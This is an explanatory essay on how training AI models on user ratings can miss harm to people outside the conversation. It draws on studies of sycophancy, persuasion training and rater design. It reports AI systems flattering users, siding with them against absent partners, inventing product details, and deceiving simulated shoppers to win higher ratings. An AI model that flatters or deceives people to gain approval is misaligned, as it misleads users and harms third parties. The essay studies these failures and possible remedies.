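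In response, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback. That could help with ratings that come too early, but the feedback would still measure only the user's satisfaction. A user whose anger the chatbot had fuelled might remain pleased with it for months, even if this had harmed the person he was angry with.

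### When customers and voters supply the reward

A chatbot is supposed to help the person who rates it, but advertisements and campaign messages are supposed to help the seller or candidate who pays for them. The audience in effect rates them by clicking, buying or voting, and lives with some of the consequences. A company can train a model on these reactions just as it can on hearts.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on audience approval. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 different people, who compared two versions of each message and chose one. The models learned from the winning messages, and in a second training method they also learned to predict what the audience thought of both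 versions.

GPT-4o then compared each message with its source, such as the product description, and looked for false or harmful content. These are the results for the second training method:

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
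| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou's summary makes this sound worse. The 188.6% rise in disinformation it reports on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. That effect is large and consistent, but Llama's posts became more accurate under the same training. The summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and two of the checks found the same rate of misrepresentation before and after training, so the 14% rise comes entirely from the third.

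El and Zou also repeated the experiments with simulated audience members described only by age, income and similar details, not by a life story. This time, misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose more clearly, from 2.4% to 3.6%, and populist language in campaign statements increased again. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Training on an audience's choices can therefore make messages less honest, but how often it does so depends on the model, the task and the audience.

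Some of the false claims are so small that a reader would be unlikely to notice them. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the news article was "at least 78". The models made these claims even though El and Zou had instructed them to stay truthful.

The study also tested one of the sales models on people, who compared pairs of product descriptions and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. The trained model's description won 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), about as often as it had with the simulated audience. None of this measures the audience's welfare directly. The checks for false content come closest, because a buyer who wanted silicone would be disappointed to receive something else, but the study did not follow anyone who bought a product.

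Meta has tried similar training in its real advertising business. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that suggests new wording for an advertiser's text. Advertisers had often run several texts with the same picture and target audience, so Meta could see which wording drew more clicks. It trained a reward model on pairs of these texts, then trained AdLlama to write text that the reward model scored highly.

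For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model that imitated good examples. The click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, was about 3.3% for advertisers with AdLlama and about 3.1% for the others. This is a relative increase of 6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their texts, which suggests that they liked its suggestions.

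The main outcomes were clicks, views and the number of advertisements and variations that advertisers created. Advertisers usually want purchases, but Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a proxy because purchases are so rare that the data would be much noisier. Clicks are an even more ambiguous measure of whether the person who clicks benefits. Someone who is glad to discover a nearby bookshop and someone who finds the offer less attractive than the text suggested each add one click.

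An advertiser has to approve each text before Facebook shows it. This gives some protection against false claims, since the advertiser knows the product and may be liable for lying about it, but the advertiser also gains from the extra clicks. Jiang and colleagues do not report that AdLlama's texts were misleading, and the higher click-through rate is not evidence that they were, or that the audience was better off.

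### The case for user feedback

User feedback can still reveal failures that annotators miss. An annotator comparing two recipes can see which is clearer, but a user who bakes the cake finds out whether it rises. Users also bring problems that no one thought to include in a test set. Han and colleagues similarly argue that annotators may not share the priorities of the many different people who use a chatbot, because annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote. They offer this as a reason for their method rather than a finding, and they do not count the failures that users caught and annotators missed.

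In the GPT-4o episode, the kind of user feedback that probably made the model more sycophantic also seems to have helped OpenAI discover the problem. After the release, OpenAI monitored user feedback among other signals, and within two days these signals had revealed what its evaluations had missed. The company says more generally that real-world use helps it notice subtle changes in tone and style.

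Real users may also be harder to fool than simulated ones. El and Zou point out that people can use outside knowledge and penalise invented facts, so training on real feedback might produce less deception than they found. A customer who already owns the watch case knows that it isn't silicone, but most people who read a sales pitch don't own the product yet.

A company can get much of this value without rewarding the model for approval. It can use thumbs-down ratings to choose which conversations its staff should read, then correct the faults they find. Han and colleagues also suggest holding back a new version if it is likely to receive fewer hearts, as long as separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety also count. Both uses put less optimisation pressure on the rating than training does. Someone still has to look into the reasons for the ratings, because a user may press thumbs-down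 on an answer that was wrong, or on one that rightly refused to help him sell medicine from a pharmacy.

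## What happens to people who are affected by a conversation but do not rate it?

The pharmacist's employer and patients were simulated, but real users ask chatbots about their sisters, partners and colleagues, who usually never learn about the conversation. Two studies from 2026 give indirect evidence about these people, using data from users. One measured what users intended to do after a conversation, and the other examined what users wrote and how they rated the conversation.

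### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on 3,027 ordinary requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. On average, the models were 49% more likely than people to endorse what the user had done or planned to do.

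On the ordinary requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper reports that the models' rate was 48% higher. This probably means 48 percentage points higher, or about 87% of actions, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from 39%. On the harmful statements, the models endorsed 47%.

On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time, against 0% for people. The human figure is zero because the researchers chose only posts whose top comment said the poster was wrong. This is a strict standard, since even a fair-minded reader would sometimes disagree with the top comment. But Cheng and colleagues also compared the models with paid online workers and reached the same conclusion.

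These rates exclude replies that took no explicit position. For the ordinary requests, the typical model's rate is based on only 885 replies, about 29% of the total. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that other ways of counting gave the same pattern. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so current chatbots may behave differently.

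### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out what this does to users. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer of one of four Reddit posts. They did not know that Reddit readers had judged each writer to be in the wrong.

| What the writer did | Absent person |
|---|---|
| Told relatives about a pregnancy at Christmas, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage | The sister-in-law |
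| Called a sister "delusional" for expecting the writer's daughter, aged 16, to cook dinner | The sister |
| Told relatives at her own birthday dinner that her aunt had "actually raised" her | Her mother |
| Gave a cousin's teenage daughter more expensive presents than the girl's mother had | The girl's mother |

Participants read a reply that either took the writer's side or said the writer was wrong. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply.

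In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The absent person varied by participant and might be a partner upset about an ex, someone whose affairs the participant had gotten involved in, or a friend who found it hard to hear about a new romance during her own breakup. The Decoder describes a sample conversation in which the absent person was a sibling the user had not invited to something.

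All participants then rated how right they had been, how willing they were to repair the relationship, and how good the reply was. Willingness to repair combined three statements, about apologising, doing something to make things better, and changing oneself. These are the effects of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale:

| | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
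|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, participants who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies more highly, and trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more. A company that trained on these ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise. The worked example of quality and flattery assumed this conflict between the user's rating and the partner's interests.

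The effect on repair was half a point for real conflicts (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75), much smaller than for imagined ones. Perhaps people are harder to sway about a quarrel they remember than about one they have just read. Half a point from one short conversation could still matter if people return to the same chatbot after every argument.

Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than choosing a point on a scale, though nobody sent the messages.

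The difference may be partly because the sycophantic replies said less about the other person. According to the preprint, fewer than 10% of the sycophantic model's messages in the live chat encouraged the user to consider the other person's point of view, while the critical model's messages did so much more often. Users may not notice the omission. In the experiment that varied the source, sycophantic replies affected people more when they thought the source was objective.

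Neither a warm tone nor being told that an AI had written the reply detectably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Being told about the AI did lower their ratings of the reply's quality by 0.64 points. So users can become more sceptical of a chatbot, and rate it lower, without treating the absent person any better.

### What the experiments leave open

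The experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The difference between the two groups could come from flattery making people stubborn, criticism making them contrite, or both, so it does not show whether consulting the sycophantic model made people less willing to apologise than consulting nobody. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral reply because readers often took neutral replies as approval.

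The ratings have the same limitation. Participants preferred being told they were right to being told they were wrong, but they might have liked a balanced reply as much as the flattering one. If so, a developer could protect the absent person without lowering ratings much.

The researchers also didn't know who was at fault in the real conflicts. They recruited people who remembered ambiguous disputes, so some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and the critical model would have blamed them anyway. An unnecessary apology does not obviously help anyone. This is less of a problem for the imagined conflicts, because outside readers had already judged the writer to be wrong.

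The most important limit is that the experiments measured what users intended, not what happened to the other person. The sister-in-law might want an apology, or might prefer that nobody mention the pregnancy again. The mother in the birthday story wants one, but only according to her daughter, who is the other party to the quarrel. A user may intend to apologise and never do it, or apologise a week later after cooling down. Learning whether sycophantic advice harms the absent person would require asking them, or at least observing whether the relationship recovered.

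Published replies focused on a different issue. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted the main results but questioned the human baseline. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's argument that people are also likely to be sycophantic in real social life, which highly rated online comments may not capture. Meng adds that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and discourage people from using it.

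In their response, the researchers agree that no single baseline is ideal, because people use the same chatbot for advice, editing and a neutral outside opinion. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral. They leave open whether friends and relatives would agree with the user more or less than strangers do.

Whom the user would otherwise have asked matters for the absent person. A loyal friend might flatter the user just as much as a chatbot, but a friend who knows both people will have to face the absent person afterwards and may know their side of the story. The chatbot has only the user's account. Meng's objection therefore weakens the claim that chatbots flatter more than people do, but it does not affect the experimental finding that flattery and criticism lead to different intentions.

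### What Claude users ask about other people

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, whereas the experiments used conversations that researchers had designed. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" rather than disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

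Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. A moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

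When a conversation risked distorting the user's beliefs, it was most often about another person's state of mind, such as what they felt or intended. The risk came more often from Claude agreeing with the user's suspicions, or expressing certainty about something it couldn't know (for example, declaring that a man was clearly a narcissist), than from invented facts, which were rare.

The other two kinds of risk also mostly involved people outside the conversation. Moral judgements most often concerned people in the user's life, and users who handed over decisions or actions to Claude most often did so in personal relationships. In one group of conversations about romance, Claude called partners "toxic" or "gaslighting" and told users to leave or block them. That advice could have been right, since some of the partners may well have been abusive, but neither Claude nor the researchers could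 check.

Sharma and colleagues found signs that users who had adopted false beliefs sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. Most of these users still held the beliefs when the conversation ended. Other users sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Signs of an adopted false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of a regretted or uncharacteristic action in 0.018%. The researchers consider these minimum figures because people who regret something may never return to tell the chatbot.

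These findings all rely on AI classification. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the severity of each conversation on four levels, and more than 95% of its ratings in a test were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard for such a short scale. The finding about states of mind is even less direct because the model worked from summaries of groups of conversations, which the researchers admit were not always faithful.

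The study also defines harm from the user's point of view. A man who wants revenge on his sister and writes her a cruel message himself is not disempowered under this definition, because he is acting on his own values. The researchers excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because they thought a chatbot should not empower such users. Excluding them is reasonable for a study of users' autonomy, but it removes some of the conversations most likely to hurt somebody else.

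### Which conversations users approved of

Sharma and colleagues compared these risks with user approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the risk concerned false beliefs, moral judgements or actions.

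Approval was also above average when the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was well below average when he showed signs of having acted against his own values or taken on a moral judgement that was not his own. This is partly because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret, and a user who has just complained about what Claude made him do is unlikely to press thumbs-up.

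Still, the contrast suggests that harm to an absent person can affect a rating when the user suffers from it too. If a user sends his girlfriend a message that Claude wrote and she blocks him, he may give a thumbs-down. If another user wrongly concludes that his brother is spying on him and cuts off contact, he may remain grateful for the advice and give a thumbs-up, even though his brother has lost a relationship over something he didn't do.

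The ratings have three other weaknesses. Users choose whether to rate, so those who do may differ from the rest. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have approved of something other than the risky part. And nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. However, the higher approval was consistent across topics, which makes it less likely that users just rate personal conversations more generously.

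A company does not have to train directly on these ratings, so Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 3,600 conversations in which a user asked the AI, for example, to confirm a claim or make a decision, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then generated 32 answers to each, and the preference model was used to pick the best from samples of increasing size.

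Having the preference model pick from more answers did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones. The model therefore neither favored such answers, as users apparently did, nor selected against them. It might do little to counteract an added reward signal based on thumbs ratings, like the one OpenAI used in the GPT-4o update, although the researchers did not test this combination. They also found that the AI grader sometimes classified near-identical answers differently, which could hide a small effect.

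An answer that avoids disempowering the user is not necessarily better for the absent person. If a user asks whether he owes his sister an apology, a plain yes could count as disempowering because it settles a moral question for him. Asking him to reflect on his own values would avoid that, but his sister might prefer the plain yes.

### Applicants and colleagues

At work, the person who rates an AI tool often has power over the person it describes. A recruiter may rate a tool that ranks job applicants, and a manager may rate a draft of an employee's annual review. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues studied such tools, so their results can't show how applicants or employees fare. But as in a quarrel, the person who rates the AI's response is not the person it describes, so the rating could miss harm to that person.

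Suppose 200 people apply for a job and 40 of them would do it well. Ten of those 40 have spent several years out of work caring for a relative. One tool picks ten of the 40 at random for the recruiter to interview. A second tool first removes anyone with a long employment gap, then picks ten at random from the rest of the 40.

| | Tool that ignores gaps | Tool that removes people with gaps |
|---|---|---|
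| Strong candidates on the shortlist of ten | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of an interview for a strong applicant who was a carer | 25% | 0% |
| Chance of an interview for any other strong applicant | 25% | 33% |

The recruiter meets ten strong candidates with either tool, so she has good reason to give both five stars. A year later, she would still know nothing about the carers she never met.

Surveying the applicants would reach the people affected, but they couldn't easily identify the problem either. A rejected carer knows she didn't get an interview, but not whether the tool removed her or 39 other applicants were just as good. Her rating of the process might mostly reflect her disappointment. The employer could learn more by checking whom the tool left out and interviewing a few of them.

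Some people affected by AI use at work can object to the result. When a support agent uses AI to draft a reply, the agent may like the draft because it saves time, but the customer can still complain if it doesn't solve the problem. An employee can challenge her annual review, at some risk to her relationship with her manager. But a colleague whom somebody discusses with a chatbot has no such opportunity. Sharma and colleagues describe one group of conversations, including some about workplace conflicts, in which Claude assigned each party a percentage of the blame when only one of them was there to dispute it.

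## Would different raters, or a different payer, give a better signal?

When a chatbot divides the blame for a workplace quarrel, only the colleague who asked can rate its answer. The developer could pay raters differently, ask them later, choose other people, combine their ratings in another way, or replace some ratings with written rules. Each change helps with some of the four problems with ratings and leaves the others:

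| Change | Rater can't see the benefit | Rater wants something else | Rating comes too early | Affected people don't rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pay and spot checks | Helps if the pay covers real measurement | Helps | No help | Helps if raters measure the harm |
| Ratings after the consequences | Helps | Helps a little | Helps | No help |
| Panels of affected people | Helps a little | Adds other interests | No help | Helps |
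| Agreement between opposed groups | No help | Helps | No help | Helps if both sides rate |
| Written rules | No help | Helps | No help | Helps if the rules mention them |

### Auditors whom the polluter does not choose

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Factories chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably not taking all of them.

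Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 factories, most of them textile plants, into two groups. One group kept the old system for two years. For the other, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
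2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates (soot and dust) in boiler smoke, including 73% that were just below it. When engineers measured the same pollutant, 59% of their readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

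The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Firms that worked in both groups reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. Some misreporting remained, since auditors under the new rules still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements.

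About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new arrangement (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group raise the estimate, and capping the top 1% of readings brings it down to 0.11.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for violations far above the limit. The worst polluters therefore had much more to lose from accurate reports than factories slightly over the limit did.

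Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes. They argue that the changes depend on one another, since a better-paid auditor whose work went unchecked could keep the money and still accept a bribe, and checks alone would do little if factories could keep hiring lenient auditors. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus itself helped.

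An AI company that hires outside evaluators to test a model is in much the same position as the factory. Companies could instead pay into a common pool, with an independent body choosing the evaluator and a second team repeating a random fifth of the tests. These changes would probably matter less for annotators. An evaluator who fails a model may lose the next contract, but an annotator who prefers a flattering answer is often sincere, and paying her from another source would not change her mind.

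The engineers could also check the auditors because two people can measure the same pollution. A second evaluator can check whether a flight that a chatbot claims to have booked exists. But if a second annotator reads the same one-sided account of a quarrel and likes the same answer, the company still doesn't know whether the advice was fair to the partner.

The people who lived near the Gujarat factories never rated anything, but they presumably benefited because the auditors measured what was harming them and the regulator could punish the factories for it. To protect a user's partner in the same way, evaluators would need a measure of harm to absent people, and someone would need the power to delay a model that did badly on that measure.

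### Ratings after the consequences

Hindsight feedback addresses the problem of early ratings. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested it mainly on a shopping chatbot in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). The chatbot could see a table of three products, with the price and eight features of each. The customer wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but could not see the table.

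During training, a larger language model played the customers. It talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy, if anything, and then judged which of two such experiences was better. In ordinary training it made this judgment right after the buying decision. In hindsight training it first learned how the purchase had turned out, for example that the television was not 8K after all.

An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, so a chatbot can improve its rating by raising her expectations, for example by falsely claiming that a television is 8K. If she rates the chatbot after finding out whether the claim is true, it has little reason to lie. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even when a model only simulates the outcome, as long as the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

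The score for a customer's actual benefit was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Someone who paid $1,000 when an $800 television would have done scored 0.8. As training on immediate ratings continued, the simulated customers became more satisfied while their actual benefit fell below zero.

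The researchers then had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained one way or the other:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret, judged by returning the product | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked customers only at the end of the chat would have thought the two chatbots equally good. But the participants were role-playing. They picked from a short list of questions and read answers the chatbot had written in advance, so the 64% does not predict how many real customers would regret a purchase.

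Shopping also suits this method unusually well, because the researchers could check facts such as whether a television has 8K resolution in a table. To simulate the consequences of advice about a quarrel, a model would have to guess how the user's partner would react from the user's description alone. If it wrongly assumed that ultimatums usually lead to apologies, training would favour ultimatums. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss complicated chains of cause and effect.

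A developer could avoid the guesswork by asking real users a month later, but this would be slow and many would not reply. Those who did would still not know how things would have gone with different advice, which is the comparison that job trainees lacked. Even in the shopping study, buyers learned whether their product had the feature but not whether a cheaper one had it too.

Hindsight feedback reflects the partner's loss only when it also hurts the user. A developer could also ask a simulated partner for a rating, but her opinions would be based on the same one-sided account.

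### Who sits on the panel

A developer could also recruit raters from among the people a system affects. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask who should speak for everyone an AI system will affect. A developer could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children and animals would need someone to represent them, so the rater would again not be the one affected, as when a parent rates a nursery.

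At the time, developers mostly recruited raters through online work platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Conitzer and colleagues cite Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project in which the public helped choose a model's principles instead of rating its answers.

A panel rating advice about quarrels could include people who were recently on the other side of one. A panel for a hiring tool could include applicants who had taken years off to care for a relative, and one of them might well ask how the tool treats gaps in employment. But the panel rating advice would hear only the user's version of a quarrel they weren't part of, and would rate the advice before anyone had acted on it.

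A panel also has to combine its members' opinions, which is the subject of social choice theory. Suppose 23 people rank three replies, A, B and C, in the following way (the numbers are from an example by Conitzer and colleagues):

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

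The same rankings produce a different winner under each of three counting methods. The Borda count gives a reply two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head results, which form a cycle here because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. It discards the narrowest of these victories, A's over B, so B wins.

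RLHF already uses one of these methods, whether or not the developer intended it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that the standard way of training a reward model ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does, given unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. It may protect an absent partner if enough annotators object to unfair advice, but critics say that it rewards blandness.

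The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer reply A, which takes the user's side, to the more balanced reply B. A wins if these are the only two replies, but the result can change if a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B is added. If the 60 annotators rank the replies A, B, paraphrase, and the other 40 rank them B, paraphrase, A, then B gets 140 points and A gets 120. B now wins, although nobody has changed their opinion of A or B. Chatbots produce paraphrases easily, so the result may partly depend on which kind of answer the chatbot wrote more often.

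### How much each rating counts

People with a lot at stake may exaggerate. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the developer averages the scores, an honest 3 gives an average of 5, but the third rater can lower it to 4 by giving a 0. Using the median (the middle score) prevents this, because it stays at 6 either way. But the median also stays at 6 if the 0 is sincere and comes from someone the answer would badly hurt.

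Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a similar trade-off when a system picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody can gain by lying, but a small group's very strong preference can lose to the majority's weak one.

A developer could give some raters more weight than others. Conitzer and colleagues suggest, for example, that more experienced raters might get more weight and people who copy one another's opinions might get less. They leave open whether the democratic norm of equal votes should apply to AI training.

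Wojtowicz and colleagues propose protecting people more directly, by maximising total welfare while requiring that no person or group falls below a set minimum. They prove that this is equivalent to giving extra weight to whoever would otherwise fall below it. The minimum determines the extra weight, so the developer doesn't have to guess it.

In the worked example of quality and flattery, training on the user's rating gave the user 5 and the partner −1. Suppose the company still maximises the user's rating, with the same total effort, but requires that the partner does not lose. The partner's benefit is q − 0.5f, so she breaks even when flattery is twice quality. Keeping the effort the same means keeping q² + f²/4 at 5, as before. The best choice is therefore a quality of about 1.58 and a flattery of about 3.16, which makes the user's rating, q + f, about 4.74:

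| Training target | User | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| User's rating | 5 | −1 |
| User's rating, with a minimum of 0 for the partner | 4.74 | 0 |
| User's rating plus partner's benefit | 4 | 1 |

The minimum has the same effect as counting the partner's benefit half as much as the user's rating. It saves the partner a whole point, while the user loses only about a quarter of one. The loss is not always this small. When Wojtowicz and colleagues tried different minimums on real annotators' preferences about chatbot answers, stricter ones lowered average welfare more, mainly because a small number of people had minimums that were hard to meet.

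A minimum of zero also gives only modest protection. In the worked example, it ensures that the partner does no worse than with the chatbot's average reply before training, which may not have been very fair to her. The company would still need a panel or some other source of information about what partners want. Wojtowicz and colleagues also point out that whoever sets the minimum has considerable power over everyone else.

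### Agreement between people who usually disagree

In Community Notes, a system on the social network X, volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) explains that X replaced majority rule with a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who have tended to disagree.

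*Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes the algorithm as a standard model from recommender systems, adapted for bridging. In outline, such a model explains each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The algorithm estimates the positions from past ratings, so nobody has to state their politics. If one side likes a note and the other does not, the last term accounts for most of the difference, and the note gets little credit for being helpful.

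Suppose eight left-leaning raters like a note and two right-leaning raters dislike it. Its overall approval is 80%, but the average of the two groups' approval rates is 50%. Six of the same left-leaning raters and one of the right-leaning raters like a second note. Its overall approval is lower, at 70%, but the average of the two groups' rates is 62.5%. A majority vote would favour the first note, while a simple version of bridging would favour the second.

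Community Notes had collected about 184 million ratings of over 2.2 million notes by December 2025, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). Research cited in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* found that when X displays a note on a misleading post, people repost it less and its author is more likely to delete it. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of fact-checking across languages, reports that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects.

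But many accurate notes never appear. The same study cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation didn't get enough agreement. Agreement also takes time, and some research suggests that notes arrive too late to slow a post in its early stages, when it spreads fastest. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) mentions researchers who think that the algorithm can't deal with the most polarised posts, perhaps by design.

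Bridging can also fail when raters are biased or when the algorithm measures agreement across the wrong divide. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that results on more than 15,000 simulated datasets were highly sensitive to biases such as marking down notes by political opponents. *Two Fault Lines* points out that people with the same politics may differ in how much they trust public health agencies or mainstream news. A note could therefore win agreement across one divide while splitting people along another.

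A developer could use the same idea for advice about quarrels with a partner. Some raters would imagine being the user and others the partner, and the reward would depend on approval from both groups. Flattering the user would earn little reward because it would please only the first group, while clear and fair advice could please both.

Community Notes can leave a post without a note when raters disagree, but a chatbot has to say something. Community Notes can also learn raters' political positions from their past ratings because those positions are fairly stable. With a chatbot, the same person may ask for advice one week and be the absent partner the next, so the developer would have to assign the roles. Raters on both sides could also agree on an answer that blames the user's mother-in-law, unless somebody rates on her behalf too.

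### Rules that mention the absent person

Written rules, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, can protect people no rater has considered. In Conitzer and colleagues' description of Constitutional AI, a model first revises its own answers to fit principles from a list. Another model then uses some of the principles to estimate which answer in a pair is better, and these estimates replace annotators' choices in training the reward model.

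An AI judge might apply the principle of preferring answers in which the assistant admits it has heard only one side. Such a judge would not share the user's wish to be told he was right, but it would still read only the user's account and would judge the answer before anyone acted on it.

Somebody also has to write the rules. The researchers who developed Constitutional AI said they chose their principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. Halpern and colleagues add that principles can conflict, and that someone has to decide which takes priority. In a quarrel, supporting the user will often conflict with being fair to his partner.

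Conitzer and colleagues suggest a design that would make such decisions easier to see. Raters would judge each answer separately on several principles from a fixed list, and the system would learn to predict these judgements and combine them into an overall score. Fairness to absent people could then have its own score. An outside evaluator could check whether that score had fallen while the overall score rose, which is impossible when raters give only a single thumbs-up.

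Models do not always follow the rules set for them. After training on an audience's choices, El and Zou's models invented product details despite instructions to stay truthful. Before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, it had said how its models should behave, but its release process had no test for sycophancy.

A rule about absent people therefore needs its own test. A developer could write down the facts of a quarrel and have each of the two people ask the chatbot about it, changing only who is asking. If the chatbot tells each of them that the other is 80% to blame, it has been unfair to at least one of them, even if both rate its answer highly.

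## Can benefit be measured directly?

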